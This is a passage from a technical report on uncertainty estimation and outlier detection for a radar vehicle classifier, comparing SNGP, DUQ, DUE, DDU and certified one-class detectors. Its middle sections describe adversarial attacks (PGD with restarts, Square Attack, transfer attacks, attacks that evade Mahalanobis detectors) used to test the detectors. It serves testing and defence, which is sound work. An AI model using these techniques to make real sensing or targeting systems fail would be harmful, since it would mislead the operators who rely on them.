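Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's class probabilities approach 1/K as the distance from the training data goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the hidden layers preserve distances and that the similarities follow the exact formula. The norm limit of 6 undermines the first assumption, and the random cosines violate the second.

Each SNGP logit is a sum of finitely many cosines, so it does not decay with distance. As the features move along a straight line, the logit oscillates and, at ever greater distances, returns arbitrarily close to any value it had before. A logit of 4 near the training data can therefore reappear far away. SNGP still improves on a ReLU network because its logits cannot grow without limit, so its confidence does not have to approach 100%. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues saw the oscillations as small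 periodic ripples.

The variance has a similar weakness. Ataei and colleagues warn that SNGP's approximation may drive the uncertainty to zero as training data accumulate. With 1,024 cosines, the approximation represents every input, however unusual, as a point in the same 1,024-dimensional space. Enough varied training images can determine the weights precisely in every direction of that space, and then even an input far from the training data has a low variance.

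Even without these problems, the theorem would give no distance at which confidence becomes low, whereas CCU's does. SNGP also doesn't certify low confidence throughout a ball around an outlier. An upper limit on stretching could in principle provide such a certificate, but with ten blocks at α = 0.5, the limit would permit a change of 0.55 to the image to move the features by almost 32. The similarity is almost zero by a distance of 3, so the limit would not rule out an attacker giving an outlier the features of a T-72.

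### SNGP compared with ensembles

A deep ensemble, the usual benchmark for uncertainty, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The corrupted images have noise, blur and similar damage. The detection rows give the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of outliers in the test and isn't comparable with the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

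| Result | Plain network | SNGP | Ten-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 72.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Calibration error | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 15.3% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Detection of SVHN | 78.1% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Detection of CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| Time per image | 3.9 ms | 6.3 ms | 38.1 ms |

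SNGP was about six times as fast as the ensemble, better at detection and slightly worse at everything else. Its detection results were less favourable in the 2022 experiments, which used plain confidence as the score and measured the ordinary AUC, in per cent.

| Familiar images and outliers | Plain network | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Ensemble | Ensemble of SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
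| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.6 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 79.9 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 81.9 |

SNGP detects outliers better than the ordinary ensemble when they are images of house numbers, which look nothing like the trained classes. The ensemble does better when the outliers are photographs similar to the training images, which better represent the case of an unfamiliar tank. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, SNGP scores only 0.3 points higher than the plain network.

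The third column also casts doubt on spectral normalization, because the Gaussian process layer did about as well without it on these photographs. One might expect this with a limit as loose as 6. Spectral normalization mattered more in a test on requests to a chatbot, where the AUC for detecting requests outside its 150 services was 96.9% with spectral normalization and the new output layer, 94.1% with the new output layer alone and 89.7% for the plain network.

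An experiment on bacteria is the closest to the case of the eleventh vehicle. Liu and colleagues trained networks on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on 60 classes discovered later. SNGP raised the AUC slightly, from 64.0% for the plain network to 67.2%, and an ensemble of five networks reached 67.1%. The new bacteria were still hard to tell from the old ones.

SNGP is also worth comparing with simpler changes to training. AugMix, which trains a network on randomly distorted mixtures of its images, raised the plain network's AUC for CIFAR-100 outliers from 89.3% to 92.3%. SNGP alone reached 90.2%, and the two together reached 92.5%. A supplier who already uses good data augmentation may therefore gain little from SNGP on similar outliers.

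### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Three related methods also estimate uncertainty in a single pass but measure distance differently.

| Method | Protection against feature collapse | Measure of unfamiliarity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) | Penalty that keeps the network's slope near a target | Distance to one centre per class | One centre may describe a varied class poorly |
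| DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process summarised by a set of reference points | Unreliable where the points are too few or leave gaps |
| DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) | Spectral normalization | Density of the features under a Gaussian for each class | The features may not be Gaussian |

Ataei and colleagues described the weaknesses in the last column while proposing a rival method, but the weaknesses do follow from the designs. For example, a T-72 seen from the front and from the side may produce two separate groups of features, and a single centre would lie between them.

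DUQ's penalty also makes training difficult. In a residual block, it can push the correction g towards zero, so the block merely copies its input. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, DUQ was 94.7% accurate, about one percentage point below SNGP, and took 8.7 milliseconds per image.

DDU uses the density of an input's features to determine whether the input is familiar, and the entropy of the class probabilities to determine whether a familiar input is ambiguous. Confidence combines the two. A blurred image that could show a T-72 or a T-62 would have normal density and high entropy, while a new vehicle should have low density whatever its class probabilities. This addresses the objection that confidence measures the wrong thing, provided that the new vehicle's features differ from those of the known vehicles.

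In their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ, DUE and DDU in the top tier for OOD detection with little compute, but they still treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty overall. The ratings are qualitative and cover many kinds of data, so they can help a supplier choose candidates but can't replace a test on vehicles.

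### Whether pixel distance means anything

Even if a network preserved pixel distances perfectly, those distances might be a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is. Suppose a radar image of a T-72 has 100 isolated bright pixels with a value of 1 on a black background. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes 200 values by 1, which puts it √200, or 14.1, from the original. If a different vehicle produces the same pattern without ten of the bright pixels, its image is only √10, or 3.2, from the original. By pixel distance, the shifted T-72 is more than four times as unfamiliar as the new vehicle.

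Liu and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of "semantic" distance, the difference in meaning between two images or sentences. Noise changes many of an image's pixels but not its meaning, while adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning. They prove that a network that preserves surface distances, measured in pixels or words, also preserves semantic distances, but with looser limits where the two disagree. If the semantic distance between two images is 100 times the pixel distance, the guaranteed minimum ratio of feature distance to semantic distance is 100 times smaller than if the two were equal. The result rules out the network giving inputs with different meanings identical features, but it doesn't guarantee that the features differ enough for a detector to use.

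Preserving more information can make detection worse. Liu and colleagues also tried a score that measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, adjusted for the spread of the features. With CIFAR-100 outliers, the AUC of this score was 89.1% for the plain network and 74.2% for SNGP. They suspected that SNGP had kept features of the background, which distorted the distances.

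This could be a serious problem on MSTAR, because Shaya found that a vehicle's type can often be predicted from the ground around it. A distance-aware network might flag a known T-72 on new ground and accept an unknown vehicle on familiar ground. A useful test would replace a known vehicle with an unknown one on the same ground, then move the known vehicle to new ground, and check which change raises the uncertainty more.

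### Finding a layer that has not collapsed

If collapse happens mainly in the last layers, a detector can use features from an earlier layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. They choose an intermediate layer of an existing network and fit a new probabilistic model to its features, without retraining the network.

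The method chooses a layer using two measurements on familiar images. The first is the variation of features within classes divided by their total variation. This ratio should be above 0.2, because a lower one means that the features of each class have shrunk almost to a point. The second is how accurately images can be classified by finding the class whose average features are nearest. Early layers usually classify poorly this way, and late layers usually have too little variation within classes, so the method picks the most accurate layer with a ratio above 0.2. It then compresses that layer's features, because intermediate layers are often very large.

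In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse happened earlier, but some intermediate layers still met both requirements. A different network augmented in this way had a calibration error of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.3% for the original and 2.2% for a version retrained with spectral normalization. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%.

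Jimenez and Katzfuss also tested DDU on digits, with clothing as the outliers. On a ResNet-18, the AUC was 99% whether they used spectral normalization, the intermediate layer or neither, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. On VGG-16, an older network without residual blocks, the intermediate layer raised the AUC from 93% to 100%.

The approach is attractive for a vehicle classifier already in service because its labels don't have to change. But both measurements use only familiar images, so they show that different T-72 images still have different features without showing that an unfamiliar tank's features differ from those of every T-72. A supplier would have to test that separately, with outliers much closer to the trained classes than clothing is to digits.

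### Error bounds that grow with distance

Ataei and colleagues replace the statistical tendency with a worst-case bound on the error |f̂(x) − f(x)| at every input x, where f̂ is a network that approximates an unknown function f. The bound relies on the assumption that f has a known limit on how fast it can change.

The simplest bound of this kind needs only three numbers. Let e be the error at the nearest training point x₀, and let L and L̂ limit the slopes of the true function and the network. Moving from x₀ to x can change each function by at most its slope limit times the distance, so

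$$|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; e + (L + \hat L)\,\|x-x_0\|$$

With e = 0.1, L = 1 and L̂ = 2, the error is at most 0.4 at a distance of 0.1 and at most 1.6 at a distance of 0.5. The bound rises steadily with distance and requires no assumptions about probabilities.

Ataei and colleagues propose K-DAREK, a method that gets its error bounds from its architecture. Each input variable passes through its own small network with spectral normalization. The method adds up the results and feeds them to splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at fixed points called knots. Standard results on splines limit the error according to the distance from the nearest knot, and the knots come from the training data. K-DAREK was about four times as fast as an ensemble of comparable networks. An earlier version violated the error bound in up to 8.2% of cases, and K-DAREK eliminated these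 violations.

Those violations show how much the proof depends on its assumptions. It no longer applies if the true function changes faster than the assumed limit, so Ataei and colleagues tested how the violation rate grew when they underestimated that limit. An engineer may know a reasonable limit for a physical quantity such as a robot's position. But the true function for vehicle labels jumps from one class to another, so its rate of change is limited only if images of different classes are always some minimum distance apart. An eleventh type of vehicle has no correct label, so there is no error to bound.

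The tests covered predicting numerical quantities and controlling several moving agents, with up to 200 input variables. A radar image has 16,384 pixels, so for now the method is better suited to a controller that acts on a few measurements than to image recognition, though its principle also applies to detection.

### One-class classifiers that also give a certificate

The distance from an image to its nearest training image is a certified detection score, because moving the image by r changes this distance by at most r. If an outlier lies 3 units from the nearest training image and the detector flags anything farther than 2, it will still flag the outlier after any change smaller than 1. The score is provably robust and perfectly distance-aware, but it measures distance in pixel space, so it would rank the shifted T-72 as more unusual than the new vehicle.

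*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune et al., 2023) proposes that a neural network can learn a more useful score with the same robustness. The network is a one-class classifier, which decides whether an input is familiar without distinguishing the trained classes. Its score approximates the signed distance to the edge of the region that contains the training data, positive inside and negative outside. Training uses real examples and artificial points generated outside the region.

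The network is 1-Lipschitz by construction, meaning that its score S can never change by more than the distance its input moves:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} S(z+\delta) \;\le\; S(z) + r$$

Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network and one addition, without random copies, intervals or a separate verifier. The certificate also applies to every radius at once. SNGP limits its layers too, but a limit of 6 per layer compounds with depth, whereas a limit of 1 per layer stays at 1 for any number of layers.

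In a small example, three familiar images have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three outliers have scores of −0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. The AUC on unaltered images is 100%. At a Euclidean radius of 0.55, the certified upper limits on the outliers' scores are −0.15, 0.25 and 0.65. The familiar image's score exceeds the outlier's limit in six of the nine pairs, so the guaranteed AUC is 66.7%. For CIFAR-sized images, the same guarantee holds for the L-infinity ball of radius 0.01, which lies inside this Euclidean ball.

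The construction guarantees only the certificate. A network that gives every input the same score is also 1-Lipschitz, but it can't detect out-of-distribution inputs. To behave like a distance, the score must fall by one unit for each unit an input moves away from the data, and training can encourage this but not guarantee it. The artificial points also matter because they determine where the network learns to place the edge of the familiar region.

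A one-class network of this kind could replace ProoD's discriminator alongside an ordinary vehicle classifier. The logistic function would turn its score S into the probability d that an image is familiar. An outlier that scores −3 can score at most −2 after any change of length 1, so d would be at most 11.9%, and with ten classes ProoD's formula would limit the final confidence to 20.7%. The supplier would still have to show that images of unfamiliar tanks score as low as −3.

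## Testing the detector with adversarial attacks

SNGP and most other distance-aware networks have no certificate, so attacking them is the only way to learn how they handle altered outliers. Certified detectors need attacks as well, because the certified bound may be far above the true worst case. But an attack that searches the ball around an outlier poorly can make a fragile detector look robust.

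### How the search works and how it fails

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an image in the ball and computes the gradient of the detection score s, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score. It moves every pixel by a small step η in that direction, then returns any pixel that has gone too far to the edge of the ball:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla s(x_t)\big)$$

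Here Π is the return to the ball. The tester repeats the step many times and keeps the highest-scoring image.

The two-input network used earlier to explain IBP shows how this can go wrong. With a radius of 0.1, the search starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) are both exactly zero. Standard software returns a gradient of zero there, so the search never moves and the tester records a confidence of 50%. From (0.52, 0.47), where the first unit is active, two steps of 0.05 reach (0.6, 0.4) and a confidence of 59.9%, the true maximum in the ball. Both units are off in a quarter of the ball, so one random start in four fails, and five random starts all fail about once in a thousand attempts.

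Vanishing gradients are a much worse problem in real detectors, because training on outliers pushes a network to give the same output everywhere around them. Meinke and colleagues consider this a bigger obstacle in attacks on outliers than in attacks on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, for the GOOD networks trained on digits, most outliers lay in completely flat regions. With a radius of 0.3, random starting points often did too.

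Attacks work better when they start from varied points. For the digit networks, Bitterwolf and colleagues started some searches within 0.01 of the original image and others from a version with as much contrast as the ball allowed, which was more likely to give a usable gradient. They also ran transfer attacks, starting from the best images found against every other network in the comparison. One network looked much more robust when they left out the transfer attacks.

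Meinke and colleagues instead lowered the contrast, starting from a version of the outlier moved as close to mid-grey as possible. They also used Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that raise the score, so it needs no gradient. Nobody has shown which starting points suit radar images, so a tester should try both higher and lower contrast.

The table compares these two evaluations with two weaker ones. The first is from *ATOM*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested their own defence. The second is an attack study, *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022).

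| Evaluation | Gradient search for each outlier | Additional searches |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 500 steps with five random restarts | For digits, 200 steps from a high-contrast version and from other networks' best images |
| ProoD | 500 steps with five random restarts | 200 steps from each of seven starting points, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries |
| Chen and colleagues | 40 steps from a random start | None |
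| Zeng and colleagues | Ten steps from the unaltered image, or one step for ensembles | None |

The 200-step searches in the first two rows start with a step size of 0.1, halve it whenever a step fails to raise the confidence, and otherwise increase it by 10%. The seven starting points for ProoD are the low-contrast version, three random points in the ball and three copies of the outlier with very faint noise. In total, the ProoD evaluation uses 3,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on each CIFAR outlier, or nearly nine million runs of the network for 1,000 outliers.

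Every search should maximise the score that the deployed system compares with its threshold. For ProoD, this is the combined confidence, not the classifier's own confidence. The tester needs the network's weights to compute gradients. If the supplier provides only the scores, the tester can use only transfer attacks and gradient-free searches, and the results are less trustworthy.

### Defences trained on attacked outliers

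ACET, from Hein and colleagues, is outlier exposure with an attack inside the training loop. At each step, PGD looks for the worst version of each training outlier, and the network learns to give it low confidence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z)} L_{\text{out}}(z')\Big]$$

L_out is the outlier exposure loss or a similar one. GOOD replaces the maximum with a proven upper bound, whereas ACET uses the value its attack finds, which is a lower bound. An ACET network can therefore reduce its loss either by becoming robust or by making the maximum hard for that attack to find.

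ATOM extends this by giving the network an extra output for outliers, so a ten-class classifier has eleven outputs, and the detection score depends on the probability of the eleventh. It also selects its training outliers, because most images in a large web collection are too easy for the network to learn from. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 data, ATOM ranks 400,000 random outliers by how familiar they look, skips the 50,000 most familiar, and trains on the next 100,000. Chen and colleagues justify this with a theoretical model in which the images nearest the familiar data are unlabelled members of the trained classes, so it makes sense to leave them out.

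Chen and colleagues tested detectors for CIFAR-10 against attacks with a radius of 8/255. The AUC, averaged over six sets of outliers, was 88.9% for ATOM, 78.1% for ACET and 0.3% for outlier exposure. ATOM's FPR95 was 20.6%. It rose by 23.8 points without outlier selection and by 79.4 points without attacks during training.

Meinke and colleagues then ran their stronger attacks at a radius of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. They tested the networks that Chen and colleagues had published. They also used the original code to retrain both methods with a ResNet-18, the smaller radius and outliers from OpenImages. These are the adversarial AUCs on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

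| Outliers | ATOM, published | ATOM, retrained | ACET, published | ACET, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 14.4 | 21.7 | 80.5 | 4.0 |
| SVHN | 8.6 | 24.1 | 87.6 | 4.6 |
| Classrooms | 40.0 | 20.1 | 95.0 | 3.7 |
| Smooth noise | 18.8 | 73.2 | 98.3 | 40.2 |

On the three sets of photographs, the retrained ATOM network fell to between 20% and 24%, and the retrained ACET network to around 4%. The published ATOM network had an AUC of 8.6% for SVHN, one of the six sets behind the original average of 88.9%. That result used a smaller perturbation limit than 8/255, so the network's true worst-case AUC at 8/255 can be no higher than 8.6%. Chen and colleagues had used far fewer steps and starting points in their attacks, and against ACET they had maximised a related loss instead of the confidence itself. It is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

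The table shows that the published ACET network did better than the retrained one on CIFAR-10, although Meinke and colleagues write that the published networks did even worse than the retrained ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues' own ACET network also did well at the same radius. These networks may be robust, or they may still be too flat for the attacks to work. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the published ACET network scored at most 2.1% on each of the four sets.

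Adversarial training on outliers therefore seems to give very different results from one run to the next, and Meinke and colleagues observed that it sometimes produces almost no robustness. A buyer should test the delivered network and repeat the test whenever the supplier retrains it. Even successful training can reduce accuracy. A retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 kept adversarial AUCs of 50% to 81%, but its accuracy was 68.3%, nine points below that of outlier exposure.

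Averages over several sets of outliers can hide most of this variation. On CIFAR-10, the retrained ATOM network had a mean AUC of 55% over the six kinds of outliers that Chen and colleagues used. Its AUC was 12.1% for cropped photographs from the LSUN collection of scenes and 98.4% for shrunken photographs from the same collection.

Chen and colleagues also proposed a test that takes little compute and needs only the detector's scores. They made 75 corrupted versions of each outlier, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion at five strengths, and kept the one the detector scored as most in-distribution. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUC of outlier exposure from 98.8% to 90.7% and that of ATOM from 99.2% to 95.3%. The corruptions can change an image much more than any certified ball allows, so the test covers changes that PGD leaves out.

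### Attacks on DUQ, DUE and SNGP

Zeng and colleagues attacked distance-aware networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers. At each step, their attack pushed the image towards the class with the highest current probability. They counted an image as rejected if its highest class probability was below 90%. The table shows the share of outliers rejected at each radius.

| Method | Unaltered | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
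|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| DUE | 95% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SNGP | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 53% | 39% | 59% | 76% |

At the smallest radius, the mean entropy of SNGP's class probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.04. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30, and 0.04 is roughly the entropy of a prediction with 99.5% confidence. DUE's mean entropy fell only from 1.26 to 1.05.

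SNGP's design plausibly explains its collapse. Its variance term barely lowers confidence, so an attacker only has to raise one logit, and its loose limits on stretching let a small change to the image move the features a long way. Its output is also smooth and involves no random sampling, so PGD has a clean gradient to follow. Ten steps from a single starting point are a weak attack, and a stronger one could only make the result worse, so the result is conclusive for the network tested.

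DUE's apparent robustness is less certain. Its Gaussian process estimates the prediction from random samples, so the attack's gradients are noisy and ten steps may be too few. The measured rejection rate also rose from 80% to 82% when the radius increased from 0.031 to 0.063. The lowest possible rate cannot rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the increase suggests that the attack did not find the worst-case images.

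The ordinary ensemble shows the same fault more clearly. At the largest radius, it rejected 76% of the attacked outliers but only 53% of the unaltered ones, so the attack made detection easier. The attack probably overshot by taking a single large step. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best radius differs between datasets, but a good search never has to use the full radius.

The ranking also changed with the data. For networks trained on handwritten digits, with letters as the outliers, an attack of radius 0.1 cut DUE's rejection rate from 69% to 1%, SNGP's from 80% to 17% and DUQ's from 98% to 78%. DUE's design therefore does not make it robust in general.

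The study's rejection rates cover only outliers, but a network that rejects 80% of attacked outliers is of little use as a detector if it also rejects most familiar images. The study also converted DUQ's output into probabilities, which can hide the distance that DUQ measures. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.02 to the nearest class centre and 0.0001 to each of the other nine. DUQ would classify it as unfamiliar, because familiar images have a similarity near 1 to their nearest centre. Dividing each similarity by the sum of all ten, however, turns 0.02 into a probability of 95.7%, which counts as a confident prediction. A test of DUQ for the vehicle system should attack the distance that DUQ uses, and include outliers that resemble the trained classes more closely than house numbers resemble animals and vehicles.

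Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* why that distance may also be easy to attack. Moving the features towards the nearest class centre both strengthens the prediction and lowers the uncertainty.

Overconfidence attacks lower uncertainty, and underconfidence attacks raise it. A test plan for the vehicle classifier needs both, as in Stoica and colleagues' tests of ROSS.

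A detector that catches nearly every existing attack may still fail against one designed to evade it. Ledda and colleagues describe a defence for CIFAR-10 that randomly switched off some of the network's units and measured how much its predictions varied. It flagged 96% of attacked images, with 1% false alarms. A later attack that also reduced the variation in predictions got past the defence 98% of the time, although it needed large changes to the images.

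### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not repeated the 2022 comparison with stronger attacks, but it has tested related detectors. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an image's features to the average for each class, adjusted for spread. The attack changed CIFAR-10 images by a Euclidean distance of about 12, roughly seven times the distance produced by changing every pixel value by 8/255. The network remained confident about the attacked images, so confidence thresholds caught none of them, while the Mahalanobis score caught all of them.

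Adding a small penalty for feature distance to the attack then reduced the Mahalanobis detection rate from 100% to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. It worked equally well against a second detector fitted to different data, so an attacker only has to know that the system uses feature distance. The experiment did not include SNGP, but the result makes it hard to trust any distance-aware network tested only with attacks on its class probabilities.

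The same caution applies to rankings of detectors. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares many scores under attack and finds that the Mahalanobis score generally has one of the lowest FPR95s. A detector based on distances to the nearest training examples did well on unaltered images but much worse under attack.

*Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which a variant of SNGP gave stable predictions for attacked outliers. However, the attack took only one gradient step. The variant's uncertainty also hardly grew as the attack size increased from 0.01 to 1.0, although a distance-aware model should become less certain as an input moves away from its training data.

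Gillis and Trappenberg call SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods, but its 2% rejection rate under attack suggests that this rating should count for little when an attacker can alter the input.

### Adversarial training as a remedy

Many suppliers already have classifiers trained to label familiar images correctly even under attack. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training also protects the uncertainty estimate. They attacked 23 such networks from the public collection RobustBench, using PGD with 150 steps.

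Their theory explains why it might help. Suppose that 90% of the examples with a certain appearance belong to class A and the rest to class B. Ordinary training leads to a confidence of z = 0.9. If an attacker can shift the probability by β, the best response during training is

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With β = 0.1, this gives 0.82. The network becomes less confident, so an attacker has to raise its confidence by more to reach a high value. The proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between attack and defence. It also concerns familiar data, so experiments have to test whether the benefit extends to outliers.

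For six of the CIFAR-10 networks, the team measured how well entropy separated familiar images from two kinds of outliers: ten new classes from CIFAR-100, and handwritten digits. Five of the networks behaved alike. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Outliers | Attack radius | Five networks | Sixth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | None | 81.6–83.6 | 84.0 |
| New classes | 4/255 | 74.1–76.7 | 58.7 |
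| New classes | 8/255 | 64.2–67.6 | 34.8 |
| Digits | None | 60.2–77.7 | 94.3 |
| Digits | 8/255 | 54.1–74.5 | 91.4 |

An AUC of about 65% at 8/255 is good for networks that never trained on outliers. Stoica and colleagues found an AUC of only 3.8% for normally trained networks. But at the usual threshold, the five networks accepted 69% to 78% of the attacked images from new classes, and they were surprisingly poor at detecting even unaltered digits.

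The sixth network was the best of the group at detecting unaltered outliers of both kinds, but it did worse than chance on attacked images from new classes. Its accuracy on attacked images from familiar classes was only two to seven points below that of the other networks. A supplier's figure for robust classification therefore can't replace a test that attacks the outliers.

The network that seemed hardest to manipulate in the CIFAR-10 comparison has an architecture known to hide its gradients, so Ledda and colleagues marked its score as unreliable. They also say their attack was not meant to be exhaustive, so a stronger attack may lower the other scores too.

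Adversarial training also helped the ensembles in the study by Zeng and colleagues. An ensemble trained at a radius of about 0.03 still rejected 90% of outliers attacked at a radius of 0.016 and 70% at 0.063. The test favoured this ensemble, though, because it used the same kind of single-step gradient attack as the training.

### Reading the results

Before interpreting an adversarial AUC, the tester should check that the attack works. The AUC must not rise as the radius grows, and it should stop falling as the tester adds more steps and restarts. The tester can also run the attack with an L-infinity radius of 1. That ball contains every valid image, including the most familiar ones, so the true worst-case AUC is zero. If the measured AUC stays well above zero, the attack is failing to find those images.

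The guaranteed and adversarial AUCs should be computed on the same outliers. With 1,000 outliers, sampling alone can give an AUC a standard error of up to about 1.6 points, so a one-point gap between AUCs from different samples could easily be due to chance. If the guaranteed AUC is clearly higher than the adversarial AUC on the same images, one of the calculations is wrong.

The tester can then compare the two figures. All the examples in the table use CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.01.

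| Detector and outliers | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 46.8% | The worst case is known, and it is poor |
| GOOD-80, classrooms | 70.6% | 93.6% | The guarantee is useful, and the true figure may be much better |
| ProoD, uniform noise | 35.0% | 94.7% | The proof is loose, the attack is weak, or both |
| Published ACET, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 80.5% | Promising, but a better attack could lower it to any level |
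| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.9% | The attack has settled the matter, and no proof could help |

A small gap shows that both the attack and the proof are nearly as good as they can be, but it doesn't show whether the detector is good.

A large gap between the attack result and the certified bound leaves the true figure uncertain, and the tester should try to narrow it with stronger attacks and a tighter verifier. Meinke and colleagues suspect that the wide gaps for GOOD arise partly because its confidence is hard to attack. An attack on GOOD has to raise the probability of what is essentially a random class, whereas an attack on ProoD's discriminator only has to raise a single number.

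The gap can be even larger at a fixed threshold. For classroom photographs, GOOD-80 had an FPR95 of 24.7% under attack, but the guaranteed upper limit was 100%. A buyer who relies on the 24.7% figure is assuming that the attack was strong enough.

Without a certificate, even a high adversarial AUC is provisional, because a new attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The supplier should list the attacks used, with their steps, starting points and date, and provide the network so the buyer can repeat the test when better attacks appear.

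## Checking the certified region against real sensor changes

Attacks and certificates both apply only inside a chosen ball, so a buyer needs to know whether images from a real sensor stay inside it. In sensor units, the published radii are large enough to cover rounding and faint noise, but most changes to a vehicle's image in the field are far larger.

### The published radii in grey levels

An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 grey levels, so a change from 0 to 1 equals 255 grey levels. The table converts the three radii that Bitterwolf and colleagues used to grey levels. The last column gives the largest standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise for which the whole image stays inside the ball 95% of the time.

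| Familiar images | Radius | In grey levels | Largest noise, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77 | 19 |

The noise limits are strict because an image leaves the ball if even one of its values changes by more than the radius. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. For all of them to stay inside with 95% probability, each can fall outside only about once in 60,000 times, so the radius must be 4.3 standard deviations of the noise. Since the radius is 2.55 grey levels, the noise can have a standard deviation of at most 0.6 grey levels. For a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, the limit falls to 0.55.

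Bitterwolf and colleagues chose 0.01 for CIFAR-10 because such changes are hardly visible. That size suits an attack meant to escape notice, but ordinary changes to an image are often much larger. The next table assumes an edge between dark ground at 0.1 and a bright hull at 0.9.

| Change | Largest change to a value | Multiple of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 10% more gain, for a value of 0.8 | 0.08 | 8 |
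| Thin haze of brightness 0.9 that lets 90% of the light through | 0.08 | 8 |
| Blur that averages three neighbouring pixels | 0.27 | 27 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.8 | 80 |

An analyst would hardly notice the one-pixel shift, but it changes every pixel along the edge by the full contrast. With linear interpolation between pixels, the ball of radius 0.01 covers shifts of up to 1/80 of a pixel.

The radius applies to the network's input, which may differ from the sensor's output. Shaya, for example, stretches the contrast of each radar image between its 1st and 99th percentiles. This cancels a uniform change in gain but can magnify small changes. If the two percentiles are 64 grey levels apart, the stretch turns a change of one grey level in the raw image into a change of four, which is outside the ball of radius 0.01.

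Resizing has a similar effect on L2 distances. Safaei and colleagues enlarge each vehicle to 224 by 224 pixels. If a vehicle spans 45 pixels on the sensor, each sensor pixel becomes about 25 network pixels, and L2 distances grow about fivefold. An L2 radius of 0.12 at the network's input then corresponds to about 0.024 at the sensor. A supplier should therefore state the radius in the sensor's units.

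### Why the L2 and L-infinity guarantees rarely overlap

The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR image are at a Euclidean distance of 0.55 from the image. Smoothing with σ = 0.12 gives useful upper limits on confidence only up to a distance of about 0.12. At 0.55, the limit for an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 20% is 99.99%. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an outlier got the minimum confidence of 10%, the limit would still be 93% because of the allowance for sampling error.

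Stronger smoothing could in principle reach the corners. With σ = 0.5, the limit for the outlier at 20% would be 60.5%, but that noise has a standard deviation of 128 grey levels and would hide most vehicles.

Franco and colleagues suggest in a footnote that counting only L2 certificates with a radius of at least 0.01 × √d, where d is the number of values in the image, would make their L2 and L-infinity guarantees comparable. For CIFAR, this minimum is the same 0.55. Their settings cannot produce such a certificate, because with σ = 0.12, 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the largest possible radius is 0.38, even if every copy is classified the same way. Reaching 0.55 would take about 3.6 million copies, all classified the same way.

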